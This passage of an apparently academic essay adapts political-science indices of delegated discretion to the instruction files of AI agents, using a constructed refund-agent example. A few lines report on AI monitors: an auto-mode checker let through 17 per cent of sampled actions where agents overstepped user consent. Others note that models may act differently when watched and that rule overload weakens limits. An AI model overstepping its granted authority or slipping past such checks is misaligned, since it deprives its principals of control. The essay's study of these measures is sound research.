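| Authorisation and approval | 290 | Mostly legislative action required |
| Destructive commands | 248 | Reversibility, which the statutory list lacks |
| Secrets and passwords | 140 | Exemptions |
| Personal data | 54 | Exemptions |
| Network access | 34 | Sandboxing, which the statutory list lacks |
| Other | 104 | Various |

The right-hand column is an interpretation and not part of Yan's study. On this interpretation, roughly a third of the security rules appear to fall into categories that a purely statutory list would omit. The true share may be lower, because Yan's human annotator often disagreed with the model about the subject of a rule, and the model put some approval rules under destructive commands. Yan also found that built-in controls matched few of the rules, but a coder can record a written rule whether or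 not software enforces it.

None of the nine broad subject areas that Zarzycki reports is about budgets, expiry dates or appeals, although some may include individual rules on them. Such limits are common in designs for agents that handle payments. *Mandato* gives every grant a period of validity and allows a quota on each tool, such as a cumulative limit on payments. It also has the principal decide whether each permitted use of a tool goes ahead automatically, waits for confirmation or never happens. These designs are proposals and don't show how people configure payment agents today. Still, the kinds of constraint may well depend heavily on the agent's job.

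A list of constraint categories built from one sort of agent would make other sorts look freer than they are. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle competing instructions, built its categories from real requests by developers and contains 2,836 separate constraints in ten categories, including scope, workflow and testing. That list suits coding agents but would be a poor guide to an agent that pays invoices. A researcher could avoid this problem by reading configurations from several lines of work before settling on a list, as Epstein and O'Halloran did with laws.

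Researchers have plenty of text to analyze. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) suggests searching its files for ambiguity, over-delegation and missing safeguards. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) treat about 888,000 published "skill" files, each of which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task, as records of delegation. They measure how closely the skills' descriptions resemble the tasks in different occupations. Their measure shows which work people delegate, but a skill with ten safeguards would score the same as one with none if their descriptions were the same.

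### Rules for the coder

No *Congressional Quarterly* summary divides the text into provisions, so a coder must first decide what counts as one. Studies of agent instructions differ on this. Yan keeps a sentence whole even if it has several clauses. Zarzycki divides text by meaning, so that each statement makes one claim or gives one instruction. *Harness-IF* (2026), another test of coding agents, requires each rule to be narrow enough that someone can judge from the record of a run whether the agent followed it.

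In an example from *ANCHOR*, a developer tells the agent in one sentence to change files only in a certain folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that it has finished. This sentence would be coded as one provision under Yan's method and probably as three under the other two.

A provision should be one rule or one grant that the principal could change separately, so several lines that carry out a single rule should count once. The settings file in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* has five entries that allow things and eleven that deny things, so counting every entry gives a delegation ratio of 5/16, or 0.31. But the accompanying guide describes the five web-related denials as one measure, a block on web access. The other six protect stored credentials and the files that configure the command line. Grouped by purpose, the file has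 one broad grant and three prohibitions, and the ratio falls to 0.25. The prohibitions count as three because the developer could drop any of them and keep the others. The grouping takes some judgement, so two people should do it independently and compare their answers.

Descriptions of the project should not count as constraints. On average, Zarzycki classed 30 per cent of a project's statements as descriptions and 18 per cent as references, such as lists of commands. If a coder counted these statements, a developer could halve an agent's apparent discretion by adding a few paragraphs of background.

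Developer defaults raise a harder problem because they place many constraints on an agent like Claude Code even when the user writes none. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can edit these rules, their exceptions and the list of trusted systems, but not the instructions for how the checking model interprets a request.

The coder can ignore fixed rules that apply to every user of the product, just as Epstein and O'Halloran ignore what the Administrative Procedure Act already requires of agencies. A comparison between products would have to describe these rules separately, since one developer's may be much stricter than another's.

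A default that the principal could have changed should count towards $k$, the number of kinds of constraint, because it limits the agent and the principal has left it in place, even if only by never opening the settings menu. It should not count as a provision, because the number of default rules mostly reflects how finely the developer divided them. A file with ten provisions, five of which delegate, has a delegation ratio of 0.50. Adding twenty default prohibitions to the denominator would cut the ratio to 0.17, even though the principal had written nothing new. The drawback of this rule is that the coder can't calculate a delegation ratio for an agent whose principal has written nothing, because it has no provisions.

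The coder also has to check which settings are in force. Anthropic reports that Claude Code drops certain user permissions when it enters auto mode, including blanket permission to run commands. If the owner of the settings file above switched to auto mode, the broadest grant in the file would lapse, even though the file would stay the same.

Finally, a task instruction may loosen a standing rule. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed system for checking who has authorised what, describes an agent that pays a company's invoices. The agent may pay approved vendors within limits, and a manager can approve a payment beyond the agent's own authority. Her approval covers only that payment, so the agent's limits stay the same. A coder should likewise leave the score unchanged after a single approval.

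If the principal suspends a rule for a whole task, the coder should also score the amended configuration and report this task score beside the standing score. The person who loosens the rule must have the authority to do so, and the instruction must make clear what it permits. Vague instructions make this difficult to judge. Anthropic says that "clean up my branches" does not authorise an agent to delete a batch of them. The checking model in auto mode let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, a mistake that human coders would sometimes make too.

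### A refund agent scored in full

This example is constructed. An online shop has an agent that handles requests for refunds, and its configuration has 20 provisions.

| | Provision | Gives the agent a decision? | Kind of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether a complaint justifies a refund. | Yes | |
| 2 | Choose between a full and a partial refund. | Yes | |
| 3 | Offer a replacement instead if you think it suits the customer better. | Yes | |
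| 4 | Ask for photographs of the damage when you think they would help. | Yes | |
| 5 | Decide whether the customer has to send the item back. | Yes | |
| 6 | Handle requests in whatever order you judge best. | Yes | |
| 7 | Write replies in your own words. | Yes | |
| 8 | Pass a conversation to a colleague whenever you see fit. | Yes | |
| 9 | Never refund more than $200 on an order. | No | Spending limit |
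| 10 | Get the manager's approval for any refund above $100. | No | Legislative action required |
| 11 | Enter every refund in the daily log. | No | Reporting |
| 12 | Run the fraud check first, and go ahead only if it passes. | No | Executive action required |
| 13 | Do not touch wholesale accounts. | No | Exemption |
| 14 | Refuse requests made more than 60 days after delivery. | No | |
| 15 | Return money only to the card that paid for the order. | No | |
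| 16 | Refund the delivery charge if the parcel never arrived. | No | |
| 17 | Reply in the customer's language. | No | |
| 18 | Put the order number in every reply. | No | |
| 19 | Mark returned items in the stock system. | No | |
| 20 | Close the request once the refund has gone through. | No | |

A coder could misclassify two of these provisions. Provision 8 lets the agent choose when to involve a human, so it isn't an approval requirement. Provision 14 uses a 60-day period to limit what customers can claim. The agent's own authority never expires, so this is not a time limit in Epstein and O'Halloran's sense.

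Eight of the 20 provisions delegate, so $r = 0.40$. Five kinds of constraint appear, so $k = 5$. Assume that the shop's software has no changeable defaults that would add another kind. On the original list of fourteen,

$$d = 0.40 \times \left(1 - \frac{5}{14}\right) = 0.26$$

The coding rules and the choice of list both affect this number:

| Change | $r$ | Kinds present / kinds on the list | $d$ |
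|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 5/14 | 0.26 |
| The researcher drops public hearings and compensations | 0.40 | 5/12 | 0.23 |
| The researcher drops those two and adds sandboxing, reversibility and limits on creating agents | 0.40 | 5/15 | 0.27 |
| The software holds refunds for an hour by default, so the shop can cancel them | 0.40 | 6/14 | 0.23 |
| The shop suspends the manager's approval for one task | 0.42 | 4/14 | 0.30 |

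In the last row, the delegation ratio rises because removing provision 10 leaves 8 delegating provisions out of 19. Raising the shop's refund cap from $200 to $2,000 would probably matter much more than anything in the table, but the score would stay at 0.26 because the index records only that a cap exists.

Dropping categories that no agent uses does not change the order of agents that have the same delegation ratio, but adding new categories can. Suppose two agents both have a delegation ratio of 0.50. The first has a budget, needs approval, keeps a log and must consult a colleague. The second needs approval, keeps a log, works in a sandbox, may take only reversible actions and may not create other agents. Without the last three categories, the first agent has four constraints and the second has two. Adding them gives the second agent five, which makes it the more constrained of the two.

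On the statutory list, the first agent has four kinds of constraint and scores 0.36, while the second has two and scores 0.43. On the revised list of fifteen, the first still has four and scores 0.37, but the second has five and scores 0.33. The second agent therefore goes from having more discretion than the first to having less, although neither configuration has changed. A researcher should choose the list before scoring any agents, since it would otherwise be easy to pick, even unintentionally, the categories that make a favoured product look tightly controlled.

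## Whether the statutory indices measure what they claim to measure

Fabio Franchino, who adapted the index to European law, has since become one of its critics. In *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2023) ask whether a legislature's control over an agency depends on how many kinds of constraint it uses or on how often it uses them. Epstein and O'Halloran count only the number of kinds. The choice matters for AI agents too, because a principal can require approval for one action or for fifty, and a count of kinds would score both the same.

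### Counting kinds and counting uses

Franchino and colleagues describe two views of control. On the toolbox view, legislators have a fixed set of tools, and the coder assumes that any tool they use restrains the agency across the whole law. On the design view, legislators attach whatever constraints they like to particular provisions. Each view has its own formula:

$$\text{constraint ratio} = \frac{k}{12} \qquad\qquad \text{constraint frequency ratio} = \frac{C}{P}$$

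Here $k$ is the number of kinds of constraint in the law, $C$ is the total number of constraints of any kind, and $P$ is the number of major provisions.

An early European regulation on freight charges let the European Commission postpone a deadline after consulting the Council, and penalise carriers after consulting the member states concerned. The constraint ratio counts consultation only once, although it was required for both powers. If the Commission could have penalised carriers without consulting anyone, it would have had more freedom, but the ratio would have been the same.

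Franchino and colleagues calculated both ratios for major European laws adopted between 1958 and 2016. For constraints on the Commission, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.70, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. For constraints on national authorities, it was only 0.44. Both correlations were weaker in the newer of the two datasets.

The biggest gaps are in very long laws. Directive 2013/36, on the supervision of banks, contains 7 of the 12 kinds of constraint, so its constraint ratio is 0.58, the highest in the data for national authorities. It uses those constraints 22 times in 551 provisions, so its frequency ratio is 0.04, which is below average. Two short directives on the training of nurses and midwives show the opposite pattern. They contain many detailed rules of a single kind, so their constraint ratio is 0.08 and their frequency ratio is between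 0.36 and 0.38.

Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency ratio, and they are probably right that the constraint ratio exaggerates control in long laws. A long law is likely to contain more kinds of constraint just because it is long, and each new kind adds 0.08 to the constraint ratio even if it affects only one provision in 500. But length can also distort the frequency ratio, because $P$ includes provisions that delegate nothing. If only 30 of the banking directive's provisions gave national authorities a decision to make, 22 constraints would be a lot, but the frequency ratio would still be 0.04.

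Franchino and colleagues also argue that the frequency ratio is less sensitive to coding mistakes. In the 92 per cent of their laws that have more than twelve provisions, one wrongly coded constraint changes the ratio by less than 0.08. This advantage may not hold for AI agents, whose configurations can be much shorter. In a file with eight provisions, one mistake changes the ratio by 0.125.

The refund agent scored 0.26 on the original index. Each of its five constraints appears once, so its frequency ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. If the shop rewrites the eight provisions that delegate so that each requires a fraud check before the agent decides, there will be eight fraud checks and four other constraints. The frequency ratio then rises to 12/20, or 0.60, while the constraint ratio stays at 5/14.

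The frequency ratio can't simply replace $k/14$ in the discretion index, because it can exceed 1. Three checks on each of the eight decisions would make 24 constraints, or 1.2 per provision, and the index would be −0.08. Franchino and colleagues' statement that $C$ runs from zero to $P$ holds only if no provision carries more than one constraint.

The count also depends on how the rules are worded. The shop could impose all eight fraud checks with one sentence, "Run the fraud check before every decision", which a coder might count once or eight times. According to Franchino and colleagues, the political scientists Gastinger and Heldt handle this by separating constraints that cover a whole law, such as an expiry date, from constraints on a particular grant of power. An index for AI agents would need the same distinction, because a simple count would treat a sandbox, which limits everything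 an agent does, like a rule about one folder.

A coder could instead record which constraints apply to which decisions. If $n$ provisions delegate, and $k_j$ kinds of constraint apply to decision $j$, the index becomes

$$d^* = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k_j}{14}\right)$$

This equals Epstein and O'Halloran's index when every constraint applies to every decision, as their method assumes. In the refund agent's original configuration, the ban on touching wholesale accounts applies to all eight decisions. The other four constraints apply only to the decisions about whether to give a refund and how large it should be.

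| Measure | Fraud check before refunds only | Fraud check before all eight decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint ratio | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Constraint frequency ratio | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Discretion index, original formula | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Discretion index, with the frequency ratio in place of $k/14$ | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Discretion index, decision by decision | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The small drop in the last row seems about right, since a fraud check before the agent chooses the wording of a reply hardly restricts that choice. But this variant is untested and takes more work and judgement than the original.

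### Grave and trivial provisions

None of these formulas weights provisions by importance. The shop could take away the agent's power to decide whether to give a refund and how large it should be, and let it choose a greeting and a sign-off instead. Eight of the 20 provisions would still delegate, so the delegation ratio would stay at 0.40.

Weights are the obvious remedy, but someone has to choose them. Franchino and colleagues find weighting constraints attractive in principle but difficult in practice, and they add that wrong weights do not appear to distort one ratio more than the other. A defender of equal weights could also say that errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of laws, provided the important provisions aren't concentrated in one group of laws.

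*The Constraining Power of the Purse* (Bolton and Thrower 2015) measures delegation in money, which avoids the need to choose weights. The paper is a conference draft, and its version of their appropriations measure divides budget authority by pages of congressional committee reports rather than pages of limitation riders. With either divisor, a large grant counts for more than a small one. Refund caps and spending limits could similarly measure the discretion of some AI agents, but they would miss actions that require no budget, such as deleting a customer database.

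Equal weighting is a more serious fault in an index of AI agents than in an index of laws. Someone choosing between two agents can't count on errors canceling out across a large sample. A single broad grant, such as permission to run any command, can also make most of the narrower grants in a file irrelevant. Until researchers agree on weights, they could score the same agents under several sets of weights and trust only the rankings that are the same under all of them.

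### Summaries and full texts

Epstein and O'Halloran coded laws from *Congressional Quarterly*'s summaries, and Bolton and Thrower checked the full text of two laws with extreme scores. One of them, the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968, scores zero. It capped the number of federal civilian employees, but it gave the director of the Bureau of the Budget considerable power to move vacancies between agencies whenever he thought it necessary.

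The 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American Program, which scores 1.00, forbids lending the money at interest rates that the Inter-American Development Bank considers excessive. Epstein and O'Halloran would not have counted this limit, because it isn't procedural. But in its report on the law, the Senate committee also asked for reports on the loans twice a year, and a reporting requirement is on Epstein and O'Halloran's list.

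Bolton and Thrower picked these laws because errors would be easiest to see at the extremes, so we cannot infer from the two cases how common errors are. In *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021) provide broader evidence. They searched the texts of major laws from 1947 to 2016 and a database of agency regulations, and found delegation in more than 99 per cent of the laws. Epstein and O'Halloran found no delegation in 25 of their 257 laws, or about 10 per cent.

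Part of this disagreement makes little difference to the scores. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which scores zero, lets the Treasury secretary authorise banks to receive tax payments under conditions that he prescribes. If a coder counted one of its 71 major provisions as delegating, its delegation ratio would rise only to 0.014, which would still indicate very little delegation. This argument does not justify the score of the 1968 law, which granted substantial authority.

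Relying on summaries should matter less for AI agents whose configurations are open, because a coder can usually read the whole text. It matters more for commercial products with secret system prompts, because a researcher would have to use the developer's documentation, and the developer, unlike the editors of *Congressional Quarterly*, has an interest in making the product look good.

Committee reports like the one on the 1961 law create a further difficulty, because agencies tend to follow them even though they are not law. The committees can cut an agency's funds or write stricter terms next time. AI agents can also take direction from texts outside their formal configuration, such as a team's wiki or notes saved from an earlier session. The coder needs a rule about which of these texts to include, and probably has to look at what the agent reads while it works.

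### Which laws to score

Major laws are a poor sample of all laws. Bolton and Thrower add that major laws are often one-off events, which makes them hard to compare over time. A sample of them also tends to miss the occasions when Congress takes authority away, and a law that empowers several agencies does not yield a clear score for any of them.

Researchers have found ways around some of these problems. Bolton and Thrower's measure covers agencies every year from 1980 to 2013, so they can compare the same agency across years. In *Legislating for Litigation*, Farhang compares parts of the same law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, has separate sections on voting, federally funded programmes and employment, each with its own means of enforcement. Comparing these sections holds the year, the president and the general subject constant. In *Identifying delegation and constraints in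 legislative texts*, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026) use software to code 9,319 European laws, which reduces the reliance on major laws.

Another approach is to start from the authority that agencies use. Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an American advocacy group that campaigns against broad delegation, selected statutes cited in major regulations from two separate years. *A database to track the administrative state like never before*, also from the foundation, applies a similar idea to federal regulations in general. It lists more than 56,000 delegations and classes 37 per cent of them as general grants of power. The group has an interest in that classification, but the sampling method is useful regardless of the group's politics. However, the method misses powers that an agency holds but has never used.

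The sampling problem is worse for AI agents in one respect. Open-source coding projects publish their instruction files, while a bank has little reason to publish the configuration of an agent that handles complaints. A large public sample, such as the one Zarzycki studied, could therefore give a precise estimate for coding agents but a misleading one for agents in general.

In other respects AI agents are easier to study. A configuration usually belongs to one agent, and software teams often keep every earlier version of a file, so a researcher can see when a principal granted or withdrew authority. A company could also use its logs to weight each configuration by how often the agent runs, so that an abandoned experiment does not count as much as an agent that handles a million requests.

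### Constraints that leave every option open

The index counts every constraint as a reduction in discretion, but a duty to report doesn't remove any of the agent's options. The refund agent is allowed to make the same refunds whether or not it has to keep a daily log.

The best reply is that an official who must report a decision will avoid choices that Congress would punish. Bolton and Thrower describe reports, open meetings and public comment periods as working this way. These procedures inform legislators and let interest groups alert them to problems, which may confine an agency to policies that Congress can accept.

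This reply is weaker for AI agents. A log restrains the refund agent only if the model behaves differently when it expects someone to check, or if someone reads the log and changes the configuration. Kolt's doubts about monitoring agents that work very quickly also apply. An AI index should therefore report two numbers, one for constraints that remove options, such as spending caps and forbidden files, and one for constraints that help people notice or reverse a bad choice. Approval rules belong in the first group, because the agent can't complete the action by itself.

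Some provisions both grant and constrain authority. *Legislating for Litigation* quotes a provision of the Clean Water Act of 1972 that requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to determine by regulation what quantities of spilled oil are harmful. The agency must regulate and consider listed harms, such as damage to fish and beaches, but it chooses the quantities. A principal might likewise tell a coding agent to choose a fix for every failing test and explain its choice. Whoever scores such a provision should be able to mark it as both a delegation and a constraint. If they have to pick one, the score will depend on which half of the sentence they find more striking.

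More constraints can also come with a larger grant of power. In Bolton and Thrower's data, committee reports are about 0.4 per cent longer when the appropriation is 1 per cent larger. Counting only constraints could therefore make the agencies with the most authority look the most restricted. Epstein and O'Halloran's index partly avoids this problem by also measuring delegation, but it counts grants of authority without measuring their size.

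### Inferring intentions from a text

Franchino and colleagues want to measure how far legislators intend to constrain whoever carries out a law. The law's text is indirect evidence of that intent, since legislators may copy a clause from an older law or accept one they barely noticed.

Farhang offers some evidence that detailed laws reflect deliberate work. He measures specificity by counting words only in passages that require or forbid conduct. His coders also read witness testimony from congressional hearings and recorded how many questions legislators asked and how many pages of documents the witnesses submitted. Within a law, the parts that received more attention at hearings tended to contain more detailed policy. This is an average over many laws, so it can't show that Congress meant any particular clause.

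Intentions are harder to infer from AI configurations. A developer can copy an instruction file from another project, or ask the coding agent to draft one, and approve it without much thought. The file would look carefully considered even if no one had read it.

Whether a prohibition was copied matters only for some uses of an index. If a researcher wants to measure how much formal discretion an agent has, a copied prohibition counts as much as an original one, provided it is in force. But if the researcher wants to show that people trust AI agents more than they did a year ago, they need other evidence, such as interviews or a record of which settings people changed by hand.

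### Tests for an index of AI agents

An AI index should pass three tests before anyone relies on it. The first is agreement between coders. Bolton and Thrower report a correlation of 0.98 between coders, but they were recording budget figures and page lengths, which leave little room for judgement. Deciding whether a sentence delegates is harder. Under provision 16 of its configuration, the refund agent must refund the delivery charge if the parcel never arrived. A coder who thinks the agent has to judge whether the parcel arrived will count nine delegating provisions instead of eight, which raises the index from 0.26 to 0.29.

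Coders' counts can also correlate highly even when the coders disagree. If one coder always found twice as many constraints as another, their counts would correlate perfectly. Researchers should report how often coders agree on each judgement, corrected for the agreement they would reach by guessing. They should separately test whether coders divide the text into the same provisions, because every ratio depends on that division.

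Scores should also agree with other measures of discretion. For example, a researcher could ask principals, without showing them the scores, to rank their own agents by how much discretion they give them, and check that the index follows that ranking reasonably closely. The index should not closely follow things that are supposed to be separate, such as the length of the file. In the European data, the gap between the constraint ratio and the frequency ratio correlates with the number of provisions at 0.66 for national authorities and 0.59 for the Commission, so at least one of the two ratios partly reflects length.

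The last test is whether scores predict behaviour. Epstein and O'Halloran's index falls when the president faces an opposing party in Congress, as theory predicts, and so does Bolton and Thrower's measure. In Bolton and Thrower's fullest model, budget authority per page is about 16 per cent lower when the president's opponents control the chamber that writes the report. But the two measures have little in common, so we can't use this test to tell which is better. The equivalent test for AI agents, whether principals give less freedom to models they trust less, would have the same limitation.

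Researchers can also test whether scores predict what AI agents do, using experiments that political scientists cannot run on a law such as the Clean Air Act. For example, a shop can send the same 500 complaints to its agent under two configurations that differ by one constraint. If the index is valid, the configuration with the lower score should leave the agent fewer choices to make without a human, and the agent's decisions should usually fall within a narrower range.

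The experiment would need several models, because a single model might give a full refund every time even though its instructions allow it to do otherwise, and its consistency would look like a lack of discretion. If a constraint did not change any model's behavior, the researcher would have to check whether the models had ignored it. If they had, the score could still accurately measure formal discretion, but it would be a poor guide to the discretion the agents exercised.

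## The length of instructions as a sign of constraint

Huber and Shipan's word count avoids most disputes between coders, since two people with the same text and the same software will get the same number. It is harder to show that the number is related to discretion. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) gives the example of a new health programme for children. A legislature can tell an agency to "do something" in a few words, but it needs many more to specify which children the programme covers, how they enrol and what procedures the agency must follow.

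They compare two laws on managed care for patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans. Alaska's bill, at just over 600 words, required the state's health department to start at least two pilot projects, mostly in urban areas, and let the department decide which patients had to take part. Massachusetts's bill, at more than 3,000 words, also called for demonstration projects, but it specified who should enrol, how enrolment would work for disabled and chronically ill people, when the agency could turn applicants away, and where clinics should be.

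### Medicaid laws in 48 states

To make the counts comparable, Huber and colleagues wanted laws on the same subject; they don't claim that every long law constrains more than every short one. Every state had to need to act on the subject, because otherwise a low count might only mean that nothing had needed doing. The subject also had to be contentious, so that legislators would have a reason to distrust an agency run by the other party. Medicaid met these conditions in 1995 and 1996. Its annual cost had more than tripled since 1987, the federal government had made it easier for states to seek waivers from its rules, and hospitals, nursing homes, insurers and patients were all competing for the money.

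One study counted the new words in each state's laws on medical care for Medicaid patients, leaving out spending bills and irrelevant passages. It excluded Nebraska, whose legislature has only one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several near-identical copies of its bills. The other 48 states added over 1.1 million words, an average of 24,681 per state. South Dakota added 216 and California added 277,496.

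They counted new words because some states reprint a whole law when they amend it, while others publish only the change. The choice makes a moderate difference, since new words and total words correlate at 0.83. But counting new words measures how much a state changed its law, not how much law is in force. A state that wrote a thorough Medicaid code in 1990 and did not change it would look permissive in 1995.

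Repetition can also inflate a word count. California, which added more words than the next three states combined, passes many bills that apply to a single county. Twenty similar bills for twenty counties would multiply the count without constraining the officials in any one county more tightly.

The theory behind the predictions, like Epstein and O'Halloran's, starts with legislators who distrust the executive. Huber and colleagues add that distrust leads to detailed laws only if legislators have the time and skill to write them and both chambers agree on them. They also expect legislators to write less if they have an easier means of control, such as a power to veto the agency's rules.

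The main regressions cover 38 states outside the South, where party labels were a better guide to real disagreement. Huber and colleagues use legislators' pay as a stand-in for their capacity to write detailed laws. If legislators earn $30,000 a year, the model predicts about 42,600 more words when the governor's party controls neither chamber than when it controls both. If the legislature can veto agency rules, the predicted difference falls to about 17,100. When the parties split the two chambers, the model predicts extra words only if pay is above $39,254, which was true of six states.

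These results mostly fit the theory. But when legislators earn less than about $11,000, the model predicts fewer words under an opposing governor. The theory doesn't obviously explain this, and it may just come from fitting a straight line to 38 states. The predictions also failed when Huber and colleagues tested the South separately.

The veto result complicates inferring discretion from word count alone. A legislature that can veto agency rules writes shorter statutes, but its agency doesn't necessarily have more discretion. Similarly, an owner who must approve every action an AI agent takes has little need for long instructions.

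### Checking length against detail

In their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, Huber and Shipan examined what statutes contain. In its closing chapter, *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes*, they recall that Idaho set up Medicaid managed care with a very short, vague law and Texas with a longer, more specific one. The chapter *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking* (online 2012) looks for such differences systematically, separating vague language from specific language and policy from procedure.

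Huber and Shipan sorted the words of managed care laws by subject, such as patients and providers, according to anonymous student notes on Wikisum that carry a warning not to rely on them. Laws with many words about patients also tended to have many about providers. This suggests that long laws are long throughout, not just in one section, but it doesn't show that the words are precise, because a wordy drafter would produce the same correlation.

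The notes also report that longer laws generally contain more language about policy than about the procedures for carrying it out. If so, a word count reflects how much policy the legislature decided itself, which Epstein and O'Halloran's fourteen categories largely miss. Massachusetts constrained its agency mainly in this way.

A more demanding test is whether long laws constrain the people who apply them. Randazzo, Waterman and Fix (2011), in *State Supreme Courts and the Effects of Statutory Constraint*, studied judges' votes from 1995 to 1998, including 29,429 votes in criminal cases. They measured each statute's length by the logarithm of its word count, so a doubling in length counts the same for short and long statutes. Between the shortest and the longest criminal statutes, the probability that a conservative judge voted conservatively rose from about 0.60 to 0.70, while the probability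 that a liberal judge voted liberally fell from about 0.45 to 0.35. Randazzo and colleagues conclude that detailed criminal laws, which usually favour conservative outcomes, constrain liberal judges and make it easier for conservative judges to vote as they prefer.

I would expect a loss of discretion to look different.

Conservative judges' share of conservative votes rose from about 60 per cent under the shortest statutes to 70 per cent under the longest, and liberal judges' share rose from about 55 to 65 per cent. The gap between the groups stayed the same, so the judges' politics mattered as much under long laws as under short ones. If detail had taken away their discretion, the gap should have narrowed.

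The subject of the law could also explain the shift, because judges may be harsher in graver cases. Randazzo and colleagues' example of a short statute is a Texas law against posing as a lawyer, while their example of a long one covers aggravated sexual assault. However, they found the reverse pattern in employment discrimination cases, where the law tends to favour liberal outcomes, which is evidence against this explanation. They warn that the sample was small.

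Their word counts are unusual too, because they include the legal database's notes on earlier court decisions. The sexual assault statute is 166,493 words long, presumably most of them notes, so the counts partly measure how often people have litigated a law.

### Adding words to an agent's instructions

A shop can tell an AI agent to "deal with refunds", or it can write a page on who should get a refund and how much. The page would usually leave the agent less choice, as Huber and Shipan's argument implies. But the argument fails when the extra words don't narrow the agent's choices.

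The refund agent's 20 provisions contain 171 words. Of these, 73 are in the eight provisions that give the agent a decision, so a plain word count treats grants of discretion as constraints. The other 98 words are in provisions that settle something. The changes in this table are invented, and each starts from the original configuration:

| Change | All words | Words in provisions that settle something | Effect on the agent's discretion |
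|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 98 | |
| Add 300 words of facts about the products | 471 | 98 | None |
| Add "Never issue a refund yourself." | 176 | 103 | Large decrease |
| Add a 1,000-word manual for new tools that cancel orders and issue store credit | 1,171 | 98 | Increase |
| Replace everything with "Ask me before you do anything." | 6 | 6 | Almost none left |

The product facts nearly triple the length of the instructions. They may change what the agent decides, since an agent told that a mug chips easily may accept more complaints about chipped mugs as true. But the agent is still allowed to approve or refuse the same refunds.

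The five-word prohibition adds 3 per cent to the length but removes the agent's most important power. The tool manual makes the instructions almost seven times as long while letting the agent do more, so measuring constraint by plain length would wrongly show an increase. Counting only the provisions that settle something avoids that error but still misses the increase in discretion.

The last row is the strongest evidence against using word count to measure constraint, because the shortest text leaves the agent with the least freedom. Statutes can also be short and restrictive, like the one that raised Social Security benefits by 11 per cent. Huber and Shipan partly avoid the problem by comparing laws on one complicated subject, where legislators can't settle much without writing a lot.

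### What makes instruction files long

Instruction files for coding agents contain plenty of text that doesn't limit what the agent may do. *Agent READMEs*, which examined 2,303 files, found descriptions of the software's architecture in 68 per cent of a hand-coded sample and a general overview of the system in 59 per cent. The files also vary in length; one project's had 21 lines and another's had 329.

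Length also depends on the product. The median file had 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and about 336 for OpenAI's Codex. *Agent READMEs* attributes the gap mainly to the conventions around each product, not to harder programming tasks. A researcher who compared raw word counts might therefore conclude that Codex users give their agents more freedom, when they may only have followed a different style of documentation.

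Comparing a file with its own earlier versions removes that difference but introduces another problem, because developers add more to these files than they cut. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three products. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions and 19 deleted any. A file can therefore grow for years because nobody removes old instructions, even if its owner increasingly trusts the agent.

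The files do affect what agents do. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the projects' own instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. In effect, the principal made a choice that the agent would otherwise have made differently.

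The same files led agents to run more tests and read more of the project. Agents took about three more steps per task with developer-written files than without them, so a file can settle one choice for an agent while adding work that involves other choices.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that neither the presence nor the length of an instruction file had a significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed. The result can help someone decide whether to write a long file, but it isn't evidence against length as a measure of constraint, because an agent could lose many choices and still fix the same number of bugs.

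### When agents stop following the rules

A written rule limits an agent's behaviour only if the agent follows it, and models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. In IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, a model must write a report that includes between 10 and 500 specified keywords. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes their results for the strongest models as stable performance followed by a sharper decline.

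*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored 5,993 of these reports, from 24 model configurations. With 10 keywords, every configuration followed at least 92 per cent of the instructions. With 500 keywords, the best configuration followed 69 per cent and the worst 7 per cent. The reports come from the 2025 dataset, so newer models may do better.

The number of instructions followed still rose, from about 10 to about 340 in the best configuration and to about 34 in the worst. Longer lists imposed more requirements in practice, but at a diminishing rate. This is a reason to use the logarithm of a word count, as Randazzo and colleagues do.

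Each rule becomes less reliable as more are added. If the shop's $200 limit behaved like an IFScale keyword, the agent would respect it at least 92 per cent of the time as one of 10 rules, but only 7 to 69 per cent of the time as one of 500. The shop could therefore weaken its control over money by adding hundreds of rules about greetings and packaging. The real effect could be much smaller, because a model may well follow a spending limit more reliably than a request to include a word.

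Few instruction files contain 500 rules. The refund agent's constraining provisions average about eight words each, so a 485-word file could hold about 60 at that length. The number is probably closer to 30, because Zarzycki classed nearly half of the statements in such files as descriptions or references.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment by Eliav that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each model broke at least one rule, regardless of the list's format or its position in the prompt.

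In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found failures with much shorter lists. She tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints at a time and checked the answers with fixed rules instead of another model. The strongest model satisfied every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

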